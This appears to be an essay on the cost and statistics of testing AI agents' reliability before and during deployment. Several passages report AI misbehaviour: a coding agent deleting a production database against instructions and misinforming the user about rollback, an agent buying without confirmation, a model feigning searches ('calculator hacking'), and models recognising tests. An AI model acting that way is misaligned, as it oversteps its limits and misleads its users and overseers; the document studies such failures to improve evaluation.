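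For the economy as a whole, $237 million is small compared with the roughly $3 trillion a year that people in GDPval's 44 occupations earn. Those occupations have roughly 900 O*NET tasks between them, close to the number in this example. But the benefits would be spread over thousands of employers, and each would still need evidence that the shared tasks resemble its own work. An airline with 100 types of short task could write its own 30,000 test tasks for about $1.6 million if each took an hour to write.

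Whether a single test set is worth its price depends mostly on how often the work comes up. At GDPval's prices, building a set costs as much as paying an expert to review about 2,800 outputs. A company that produces 100 outputs a day would spend that much on reviews in a month, while one that produces 50 a year would take more than half a century and should just pay for the reviews.

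## How to decide which task types deserve a benchmark

A company can start with a capability screen, which is a small trial of each task type, and build a full benchmark only where the trial goes well. Otherwise, much of its testing budget could go on work that the agent can't do yet. Only strong agents need long tests, because weak ones fail early. On average, an agent that succeeds half the time first fails on its second task, one that succeeds 95% of the time on its 20th, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time on its 1,000th.

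### A trial of ten tasks

Suppose a group of companies is considering 1,000 task types and each test task costs $1,000 to build, somewhat more than the $791 that GDPval's figures imply. Writing 300 tasks for every type would cost $300 million. Suppose also that the agent succeeds on 95% of tasks in 200 of the types and on 50% in the other 800, but the companies don't know which types are which. These success rates are invented.

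The first step is to write ten tasks for each type, which costs $10 million. A type passes if the agent succeeds on at least eight of them. A strong type has a 98.8% chance of passing and a weak one has a 5.5% chance, so about 198 strong types and 44 weak ones pass, and two or three strong types drop out through bad luck. Writing 300 new tasks for each of the 242 types that pass costs about $72 million. The total is about $82 million, compared with $300 million for writing 300 tasks for every type.

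The 300 tasks have to be new, since some types passed partly by luck. Eight successes in ten are also very weak evidence of reliability, because they give 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 49%.

The full benchmarks won't certify many of these task types either. An agent with a 95% success rate would fail about 15 of the 300 tasks, so it has almost no chance of passing a zero-failure test. The companies are paying for an estimate of the success rate to within about 2.5 points, a set of failures for developers to study, and a test they can use when a better model comes out.

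The cut-off of eight is a choice, and the table shows what happens with others.

| Successes required out of 10 | Strong types that continue (of 200) | Weak types that continue (of 800) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 1 | $46 million |
| 9 | 183 | 9 | $67 million |
| 8 | 198 | 44 | $82 million |
| 7 | 200 | 138 | $111 million |

Lowering the cut-off from nine to eight costs an extra $15 million and keeps about 15 more strong types, or $1 million for each. Lowering it to seven costs another $29 million and keeps only two more. Requiring a perfect ten costs little but rejects 80 of the 200 types the companies are looking for.

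I expect real types of work to be less neatly divided into strong and weak, and that matters more than the cut-off. If the agent succeeded on 80% of tasks in the 800 weaker types, about 542 of them would pass the trial and the total would rise to $232 million. A longer trial would then be worth the money. With 20 tasks per type and a cut-off of 18, the total would be about $125 million, although the companies would lose about 15 strong types. Ten tasks cost a thirtieth as much as 300, so even a poor screen saves money if it eliminates more than one type in thirty.

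A middling score can also mean that the task type is too broad. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an airline's agent succeeds on half of its refund tasks, the airline should check whether it always succeeds on cash refunds and always fails on vouchers. If so, cash refunds might deserve their own benchmark.

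Organisations already use small trials for related purposes. Before running its full set of tasks, METR tries each new model on a small separate set to pick the scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Such a result is reason enough not to build a reliability benchmark for that work yet. But the full scheme, in which a trial of many task types decides which ones get hundreds of tasks, is still a proposal.

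### Stopping a test early

The companies can save more by stopping each trial once its result is certain. In the ten-task trial, which requires eight successes, they can stop at the third failure or the eighth success. This leaves every decision unchanged and cuts the average trial to 5.8 tasks for a weak type and 8.4 for a strong one. It saves less than $4 million of the $82 million, because most of that cost comes from outside the trial.

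Stopping early saves more money in the second stage. If the companies write the first 20 of the 300 tasks and drop any type with fewer than 16 successes, they will drop nearly all of the 44 weak types that passed the first stage. That reduces the total cost from $82 million to about $70 million.

The companies can save much more if they only want to know whether today's agent meets the 99% standard. A zero-failure test ends at the first failure, so they can write tasks one at a time and stop there. Suppose the agent's success rate is 99.9% in 20 of the strong types and 95% in the other 180. On average, the companies would write two tasks for each weak type, 20 for each type at 95%, and 259 for each type at 99.9%. The total would be about 10,400 tasks, at a cost of $10.4 million, and about 15 of the 20 best types would pass. Writing tasks in batches of ten would be more practical and would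 add at most $9 million.

Stopping at the first failure doesn't make the test easier to pass, because one failure would have meant rejection anyway. But the companies learn little about the task types they drop. An agent that fails on its 20th task could have a true success rate of 85% or 99%. Wrong answer keys are also a bigger danger, because one can end the test of a flawless agent, so someone has to read each failure before dropping the type.

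When some failures are acceptable, testers can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tester picks a success rate that would be good enough and one that would be too low, then keeps a running score of which rate fits the results better. With rates of 90% and 80%, each success adds ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12, and each failure subtracts ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, so one failure cancels about six successes. The tester accepts the agent if the score reaches an upper limit and rejects it if the score falls to a lower one. If the tester allows a 5% risk of rejecting an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a 10% risk of accepting one that succeeds 80% of the time, the limits are 2.25 and −2.89, and 20 straight successes are enough to pass.

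*AgentAssay* (2026), which describes software for checking whether a change has made an agent worse, uses these same settings as an example. A fixed-length test would need about 109 runs. According to the paper, the sequential test would average about 52 runs for an agent at 90% and 34 for one at 80%. The figure of 34 looks too low, since Wald's standard approximation gives about 54 runs in both cases, but 54 runs is still only about half the length of the fixed test.

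Wald's test requires the tester to choose the stopping rule beforehand and stick to it. In practice, people look at the results and stop when money runs out or the answer seems obvious. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes newer methods whose guarantees hold no matter when the tester stops, and applies them to multi-agent systems. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adapts sequential tests, long used in clinical trials, to evaluating models.

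This freedom requires extra testing, which can exceed the testing it saves when the budget is small. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) considers a tester who asks a model the same question repeatedly and wants to stop once the most common answer is certain. The guaranteed stopping rule never takes effect within the paper's budget of 20 samples per question. At 95% confidence, it would require the leading answer to be 148 percentage points ahead of the next after 20 samples, but the largest possible lead is 100. Even if every sample agreed, the rule would need 53 samples to stop. A ten-task trial is too short for such methods, but a benchmark of several hundred tasks may be long enough.

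### Dividing tests between types of work

Sequential tests help a company decide when to stop testing one task type. A company with a fixed budget also has to decide how to divide that budget among several types.

The standard answer in survey research is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each group a number of tests proportional to

(the group's share of the work) × (the standard deviation of results within the group).

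For pass/fail results, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. An airline's agent might fail on 2% of new bookings, which make up 90% of requests, and 20% of refunds, which make up the other 10%. With 300 tests, Neyman allocation assigns 228 to bookings and 72 to refunds, while following the mix of requests would assign 270 and 30. Neyman allocation lowers the standard error of the overall failure rate from 1.06 percentage points to 0.96. Following the mix of requests would take about 366 tests to reach the same precision.

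So the gain is modest, and the rule has a dangerous flaw. The airline must estimate each standard deviation from a small trial. If the agent gets all ten trial tasks of one type right, the estimate is zero, and Neyman allocation assigns no more tests to that type. Yet these are the types the airline might let the agent handle alone. A simple fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each trial before calculating the standard deviation.

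Neyman allocation also shifts tests in the opposite direction from a capability screen. Results vary most when an agent succeeds half the time, so for two types of equal size, the rule assigns 2.3 times as many tests to one with a 50% success rate as to one with 95%. That makes sense if the airline wants to estimate the agent's average performance over all its work, but not if it wants to find the types it can hand over. Huang tried Neyman allocation in replays of finished benchmarks, not to choose which new task types deserve one.

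Neither rule considers how much harm a failure does. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, include it in a method for self-driving cars. They divide driving into classes of situation and estimate the chance of failure in a class after t successful tests as 1/(t + 2). The risk from that class is then

(how often the situation occurs) × (how severe a failure would be) × 1/(t + 2).

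The tester divides the tests among task types to minimize the total risk. The total is smallest when each type's t + 2 is proportional to the square root of the product of its frequency and severity, where t is the number of tests the type receives.

Suppose 99% of an airline's requests are ordinary changes, where a mistake costs $50, and 1% involve children traveling alone, where a mistake costs $20,000. If the airline has 300 tests, it should use about 99 on ordinary changes and 201 on requests involving children traveling alone.

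| Division of 300 tests | Ordinary changes | Children travelling alone | Estimated cost of mistakes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frequency | 297 | 3 | $40.17 |
| Equal | 150 | 150 | $1.64 |
| By frequency and severity | 99 | 201 | $1.48 |

The $40 mostly reflects how little testing has been done, because the estimated failure rate is still 20% after three tests without a failure. An equal division does almost as well as the best one, so an airline that can only guess what mistakes cost loses little by using it.

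Haensel and colleagues also update the frequencies as cars report where they have been. If a move to a new city pushes the total risk above a set limit, the method adds tests until the risk is back below it. They evaluated this on traffic data from two cities. An airline could do the same for its agent if a storm raised refunds from a tenth of requests to half. However, the formula only covers tests that the agent has passed, and I know of no comparable trial with language-model agents.

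### What workers want to hand over

The rules so far require a list of candidate task types, perhaps 1,000 of them. One way to build it is to start with the work people would like to give away. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this using WORKBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the O\*NET tasks in their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they would like an AI agent to take them over.

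The selection kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages paid, and took 35. Within each occupation, it kept tasks that workers rated above 3 and that an agent could do on a computer with checkable results. Experts recruited online helped turn these into 130 test tasks, half of which form an easier set.

Asking workers what they want to delegate changes what a benchmark contains. In one GDPval task for reporters, the agent edits a story using an already assembled packet of sources. Reporters most wanted to delegate checking facts against reference material. So in the JobBench task, the agent compares several years of water-quality data with official guidance, works out which communities are at risk, and assembles the material for a story.

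The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold, scored 45.9% on the harder set. Each task has a list of scoring rules, and the agent earns a rule's points only if it passes every check in that rule, so the score isn't the share of tasks it completed. Still, a score that low means the agent left out or got wrong much of what the experts wanted.

JobBench also put its tasks through something close to a capability screen. Li, Feng and colleagues ran several agents on each task several times and kept the task only if the runs together satisfied more than 90% of its scoring rules. This was meant to remove tasks with impossible or badly written rules. But it also removes sound tasks that are too hard, so a type of work that no agent can do yet could disappear from the benchmark. The filter is a very lenient test of capability, too, because agents that jointly satisfy 90% of the rules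 over many runs may each be very unreliable, as the 45.9% suggests.

JobBench has 130 tasks for 35 occupations, or fewer than four per occupation on average. It could help a company decide which occupations to look at first, but even a ten-task trial of each occupation would include more tasks.

Another way to choose task types is to look at what people already use models for. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by O\*NET task, but it can miss useful candidates because people may avoid using a model for work it does badly or work their employer forbids. WORKBank avoids this problem by recording which tasks workers want to delegate, though workers can express that preference without committing to anything. If many workers want to delegate a task but few do, a ten-task trial is a cheap way to find out whether poor agent performance is the reason.

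An airline can do better than either source by counting its own requests. In *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents* (2026), Vincent Chen, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, which sells data and tests for AI systems, advises benchmark designers to start by clearly classifying the work. Chen says the tasks can then either represent the usual workload, based on records like the airline's, or deliberately cover rare but serious failures. His example of the second approach is testing self-driving cars on motorcyclists and yellow lights, which matter far more than their share of driving time suggests. Both approaches are sensible, but a score that combines them doesn't show how well the agent handles either the usual workload or the dangerous cases.

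### When a low score shouldn't end the testing

People will use agents for work that agents do badly. An airline's staff may ask an agent to draft replies to legal complaints even if it failed half of a ten-task trial. A policy of testing only strong types would leave that use untested beyond the trial, but the trial already gives the airline most of the information it needs. Five failures in ten show, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails more than 22% of the time, so the airline shouldn't send the agent's replies unsupervised, and 290 more tasks wouldn't change that decision. If staff keep using the drafts, it would be more useful to test how many of the agent's mistakes they catch. The companies should therefore publish results for the types they drop as well as the types they keep.

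I find the objection about scaffolds more troublesome, because a poor scaffold can make a capable model fail the trial. In JobBench, GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% in the Codex scaffold, 34.6% in OpenCode and 33.1% in OpenClaw, but on management tasks it scored 30.2% in OpenClaw, 23.5% in Codex and 14.1% in OpenCode. There are few management tasks, so some of that difference is chance, but a company that tried only OpenCode could easily have given up on management work too soon. The effect isn't always so large. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of the five models compared did significantly worse when METR moved its tests to new software, but that the change made little difference to METR's overall estimates.

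Trying several scaffolds and keeping the best score would address this, but it would also give weak types more chances to pass by luck. With three independent attempts, a type with a 50% success rate would pass the ten-task trial 15.5% of the time instead of 5.5%, and the companies could build about 80 more benchmarks for weak types, at a cost of $24 million. METR avoids this problem by choosing the scaffold on separate tasks. To do the same, the companies would need a few extra tasks for each broad field, not for each of the 1,000 types.

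Rare tasks that could do serious harm need tests whatever the score. An agent that mishandles half of its bookings for children travelling alone is more dangerous than one that mishandles 1%, and it may receive one even if the airline never meant it to handle such bookings. The companies can exempt these types from the trial. If 20 of the 1,000 types were serious enough, full benchmarks for those 20 would cost $6 million. For a weak agent, the benchmark should measure more than success, such as whether the agent recognises the booking and passes it to a person. Most benchmarks count a refusal as a failure, but here it may be the best result.

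### How often to repeat the trial

Next year's model may pass the trial on a type of work that today's model fails. METR's measurements give a rough idea of how soon that might happen. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long each task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the much shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%. It doesn't report one for 99%, because that would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

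In January 2026 METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A company could plan on the midpoint, 110 days. To turn this into a schedule, it also needs to know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was 5.5 times its 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If later models have curves of the same shape, the horizon has to grow 5.5 times for success on a given task to rise from 50% to 80%. That takes 2.45 doublings, or about nine months.

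A task type with an 80% success rate has a 68% chance of passing the ten-task trial. The same curve gives the waiting time for task types that start with higher or lower success rates.

| Success rate at the first trial | Doublings needed to reach 80% | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 17.7 |

A company could therefore retry the task types that nearly passed after three or four months, the middling ones after nine, and the poor ones after a year and a half. Getting from 80% to 95% would take about ten more months on this curve, so an agent that passes the trial is still far from ready for unsupervised work.

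These intervals depend on the doubling time, which has changed. The nine months would become about 7 at the rate since 2024, about 11 at the rate since 2023, and about 16 at METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, a doubling time of 196 days. The choice of period matters more than the details of the analysis. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error would mostly cancel out here because the calculation uses only the ratio of two horizons.

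The calculation also treats every doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 models and found that this is roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Most conversations with an airline's customers fall in that range. If the same holds for them, an agent may become good at many types of request at about the same time, and a company that retries them one by one on a fixed schedule would retest most of them late.

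It is less certain that a trend from software applies to other work at all. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but from very different starting points. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that real work lags far behind METR's trend. At 80% success, Naam's projections from that trend give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data on its own staff's work suggest, and 41 times as long as Google's data suggest. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts. If horizons for an airline's work double half as fast as METR's, the middling types need a new trial every year and a half.

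Models also seem to lag on work that depends on judgement, though they are improving. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. But the same article says newer models reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A company that tried models on such work in 2025 and rejected them should test them again.

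Progress also comes in jumps when new models are released. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If both estimates are accurate, that jump would raise a 50% success rate to about 67%.

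It therefore makes sense to repeat the trial whenever an important new model appears, if the company can afford to, and it usually can. The tasks already exist, so running all 10,000 again costs about $18,400 at $1.84 per run, provided programs can check the results and nobody has used the tasks to train or repair the agent. If experts have to check each result at $86, checking costs $860,000, and the company can save money by using the intervals in the table, which leave the weakest types for later.

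Frequent trials produce more false passes. A task type that stays at 50% has about a 20% chance of passing at least one of four independent trials, and each false pass could lead to a $300,000 benchmark. The companies can guard against this by requiring a second trial on ten new tasks before they build a benchmark. The second trial costs $10,000 per type, a thirtieth of the cost of a benchmark.

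## What agents in use can show

When an airline's staff check an agent's refunds before paying them, each check also provides a test result. The requests are real, an expert judges how the agent handled each one, and the agent will continue to handle the same mix. A zero-failure test of 99.9% reliability needs 2,995 reviewed refunds, which would take three days at 1,000 refunds a day. At GDPval's prices, a review costs $86, compared with $791 to build a test task, and the airline would have to pay for the review anyway.

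But ordinary business records can make an agent look better than it is. If staff correct 95% of its mistakes, the payment records will show only a twentieth of its real failure rate. To avoid this, the airline has to save each draft before anyone edits it and count every correction as a failure. Comparing the drafts with the edited versions won't reveal mistakes that staff overlook, so the airline also has to plant errors or have the work reviewed a second time.

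Staff may also keep the hard cases. Suppose one refund in ten involves a voucher, and the agent fails on 20% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is then 2.9%. If staff handle four in five voucher refunds without the agent, its measured failure rate falls to 1.4%. The airline could correct for this by having the agent draft replies to a random sample of the requests that staff keep.

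### How supervision changes with experience

People also supervise an agent differently once they are used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users, with roughly 750 sessions according to The Decoder, do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

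Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but neither figure measures reliability. A user may interrupt because the agent made a mistake or because they changed their mind, and an uninterrupted turn may contain a mistake that nobody noticed. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session.

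Anthropic also studied individual actions by agents its customers had built, and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. About 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which would be about 8,000 in its sample of 998,481. These figures are based on Claude's reading of the records, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

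The same records can also yield very different success rates, depending on how one counts partial and unconfirmed successes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to assess about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When users had at least an intermediate grasp of the task, the model judged 91–92% of sessions at least partly successful, but only 28–33% met the stricter standard of full success with hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic didn't observe whether anyone later used the work.

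Success also depended on the user. Novices reached the stricter standard in 15% of sessions. When a session ran into trouble, they abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An airline that first tries an agent with its most experienced staff may get a result that won't hold for new recruits.

### What a revert rate misses

Software companies can measure failure without reading transcripts. Teams can revert a change that turns out badly, and the share of changes they revert is easy to calculate.

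*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly.

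He and colleagues estimated AI's contribution by comparing how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They put the gain at about 1.5 times. Its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The flat revert rate is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but weak evidence that the new code is as sound as the old. A team reverts only the faults it notices, and people were looking less closely. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. In a hypothetical case, if the share of faulty changes doubled from 5% to 10% while the share of faults that the team noticed and reverted halved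 from 40% to 20%, the revert rate would stay at 2%.

Reverts miss the many faults that teams repair with a further change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. In a rough check, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks. Reverts also miss outages, code that will be hard to maintain, and everything a developer corrected before merging.

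Review is thinner at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI software projects. Human reviewers typically checked a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, they wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had written on all changes in early 2024.

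An airline that counts reversed refunds would similarly miss many overpayments, because customers usually complain only when they receive too little.

### Three failures that reached users

Rabanser and colleagues revisit three products that failed in public. Replit's coding agent deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave business owners illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that testing with their measures could have identified each weakness before release. But they matched the measures to the failures afterwards and didn't test the products themselves. Whether such tests would have worked depends on what they contained and how often each product failed.

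The claim is most convincing for the chatbot. Lawyers could have written 100 questions with known answers, and a chatbot that gets 3% of them wrong on average would have had a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong. The test needs known answers because a chatbot could give every user the same illegal advice. It would then pass the check that Rabanser and colleagues suggest, which is whether different users get different answers.

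A program could check whether Operator asked for confirmation before each purchase. If Operator skipped this step once in 100 purchases, a test of 299 purchases would very probably reveal the fault, but if it did so once in 1,000, the test would probably miss it. One widely reported purchase doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

Replit's failure would have been the hardest to catch by running tasks. A tester would have needed a realistic production database, an instruction to leave it alone, and a session with conditions that could lead the agent to disobey. If the agent deleted the database once in 10,000 such sessions, a tester would need to run 29,956 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion.

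A single check of the agent's permissions would have shown that it could delete the database. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit responded largely by restricting what the agent could do. The company separated development databases from production ones, added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, and improved its system for restoring data. Recovery needed attention too, because the agent had told the user, Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, and Lemkin then recovered the data manually. When a company can block a severe failure, doing so takes far less work than proving that the failure is rare.

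### Releasing an agent in stages

If a company can tolerate occasional failures, releasing the agent in stages limits the harm while evidence accumulates. Staff first review every case, then a random sample, and finally only the exceptions, such as large refunds or cases the agent flags as uncertain. The table applies this to an airline that handles 1,000 refunds a day, assuming that reviewers catch every mistake in the cases they check. The airline wants fewer than 1% of refunds to be wrong before it moves to sampling, and fewer than 0.1% before it reviews only exceptions.

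| Stage | What staff review | Reviews without an error | Time needed | Average number of wrong refunds paid before staff find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Every refund, before payment | 299 | Under a day | 0 |
| Sample | A random 10% | 2,995 | 30 days | 9 |
| Exceptions | Flagged refunds and a random 1% | 2,995 to confirm the standard again | 300 days | Up to 99 |

The airline needs as many reviews with sampling as without it. Sampling spreads them over a month, so they cover more kinds of day, and it lets most refunds go out without waiting for staff. Because the reviews should cover different kinds of day, the airline shouldn't leave the first stage after a single quiet morning, even though it will have its 299 reviews by then.

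The last column doesn't depend on how often the agent fails. If staff review one refund in ten at random, each mistake has a one-in-ten chance of being reviewed, so on average they miss nine before they find the first. Those nine cost $450 at $50 a mistake, but $180,000 at $20,000 a mistake, the figure used earlier for children travelling alone. Staff should therefore keep reviewing every booking of that kind.

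The final stage still needs a random sample because an agent can be wrong without flagging anything. If staff checked only flagged refunds, they would not learn how many of the others were wrong.

The sampling stage can continue after an error if the airline decided beforehand to allow one error across about 4,740 reviews, which adds about 17 days. If the airline changes the agent in response to the error, the count starts again.

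Changes made outside the team that runs an agent can also mean that the count of tested tasks has to start again. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, argues that most changes in an agent's behaviour originate there, as when a provider retires a model version or someone revises a policy. In one of Song's examples, an update raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but does 4% worse on a compliance rule, such as one against leaking personal data. Song proposes a separate pass mark for each situation, daily expert checks of a sample, and a switch that sends everything back to human review. The paper illustrates this method with constructed examples and reports no field results.

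How far back the airline should go depends on the change. A new rule about vouchers affects only voucher refunds, so the rest of the record may still count, but a new model can affect any of the agent's behavior. If the airline replaces its model every 90 days, the final stage yields only 900 random reviews of each version, enough to show a failure rate below about 0.33% but not the 0.1% it started with. To show a lower rate, the airline has to review more or find a way to apply evidence from one version to the next.

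### Replaying real requests before release

One way to carry evidence over is to run the new model on requests that the old one has handled. OpenAI did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message and having a new model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI used the results to forecast the new model's behaviour after release, then tested the forecasts by running the same checks on real conversations.

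The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

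Overall, replay was about as accurate as assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. But there were also 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, and replay was more accurate for 8 of those. Replay is therefore most useful when an update changes how often the model misbehaves, which is when an airline most needs a warning.

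Models also have trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of benchmark runs. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than it would with customers.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and databases. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulations were easy to spot when the model had only the conversation. When it was given the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, another model did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones.

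An airline could replay logged refunds as realistic test tasks instead of writing new ones. Running a new model on 2,995 of them at $1.84 each would cost about $5,500, and the refunds that staff approved could serve as the answer key. The airline would have to restore the booking records to their earlier state and simulate the rest of each conversation, since a customer's next message depends on what the agent just wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply per ChatGPT conversation, although they report that simulating more made no meaningful difference in early experiments.

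A clean replay could justify starting a new model at the sampling stage, but not skipping that stage. If the airline forecasts a failure rate of 0.7% and that is too low by the typical factor of 1.5, the true rate is just over 1%. The post-release check uses the same grading model as the forecast. If that model overlooks a kind of mistake, it will probably do so both times, and the two figures will agree despite missing it. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

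### Limiting trust to a declared use

Whatever evidence a company collects applies to one agent doing one job under particular controls. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks write those limits down. The lead author is a former acting head of a US banking regulator, and the work is linked to MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. Each profile makes a claim about one deployed agent, with four parts:

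- how independently it works, on a five-step scale from giving suggestions to acting without approval
- where it works, including the customers, data and country
- which of 12 classes of action it may and may not take, from reading records to creating other agents
- which controls contain it, such as spending limits and human approval.

The claim no longer applies if the agent steps outside any of these limits, or after certain changes, including a switch to a new model that could behave differently. An airline's profile might cover cash refunds under $500 for domestic flights, and a program might block larger ones. The airline could then leave vouchers and international tickets out of its tests until it wanted the agent to handle them.

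A bank can support a profile at three levels: its own documents, its own tests, or the same tests run by an independent assessor. The overall level is the lowest that any of the four parts has reached, so thorough tests of what an agent may do can't make up for an untested approval process.

Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent as needing human approval only if the records show that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers automatically accept everything, they would move the agent to a more autonomous class, even if policy requires approval. Banks could also plant errors to check whether reviewers catch them. The software company that He and colleagues studied might have trouble meeting this standard, since reviewers there approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment, although they may still have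 read some of those carefully.

The proposal is a working draft that leaves the number of test runs to each test plan. Two banks could both report that they found no critical failures when testing an agent, even if one used 30 tasks and the other 3,000. By the zero-failure formula, the first result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and the second with a rate of up to about 0.1%. A profile would be much more informative if it had to include the number of distinct tasks behind each claim.
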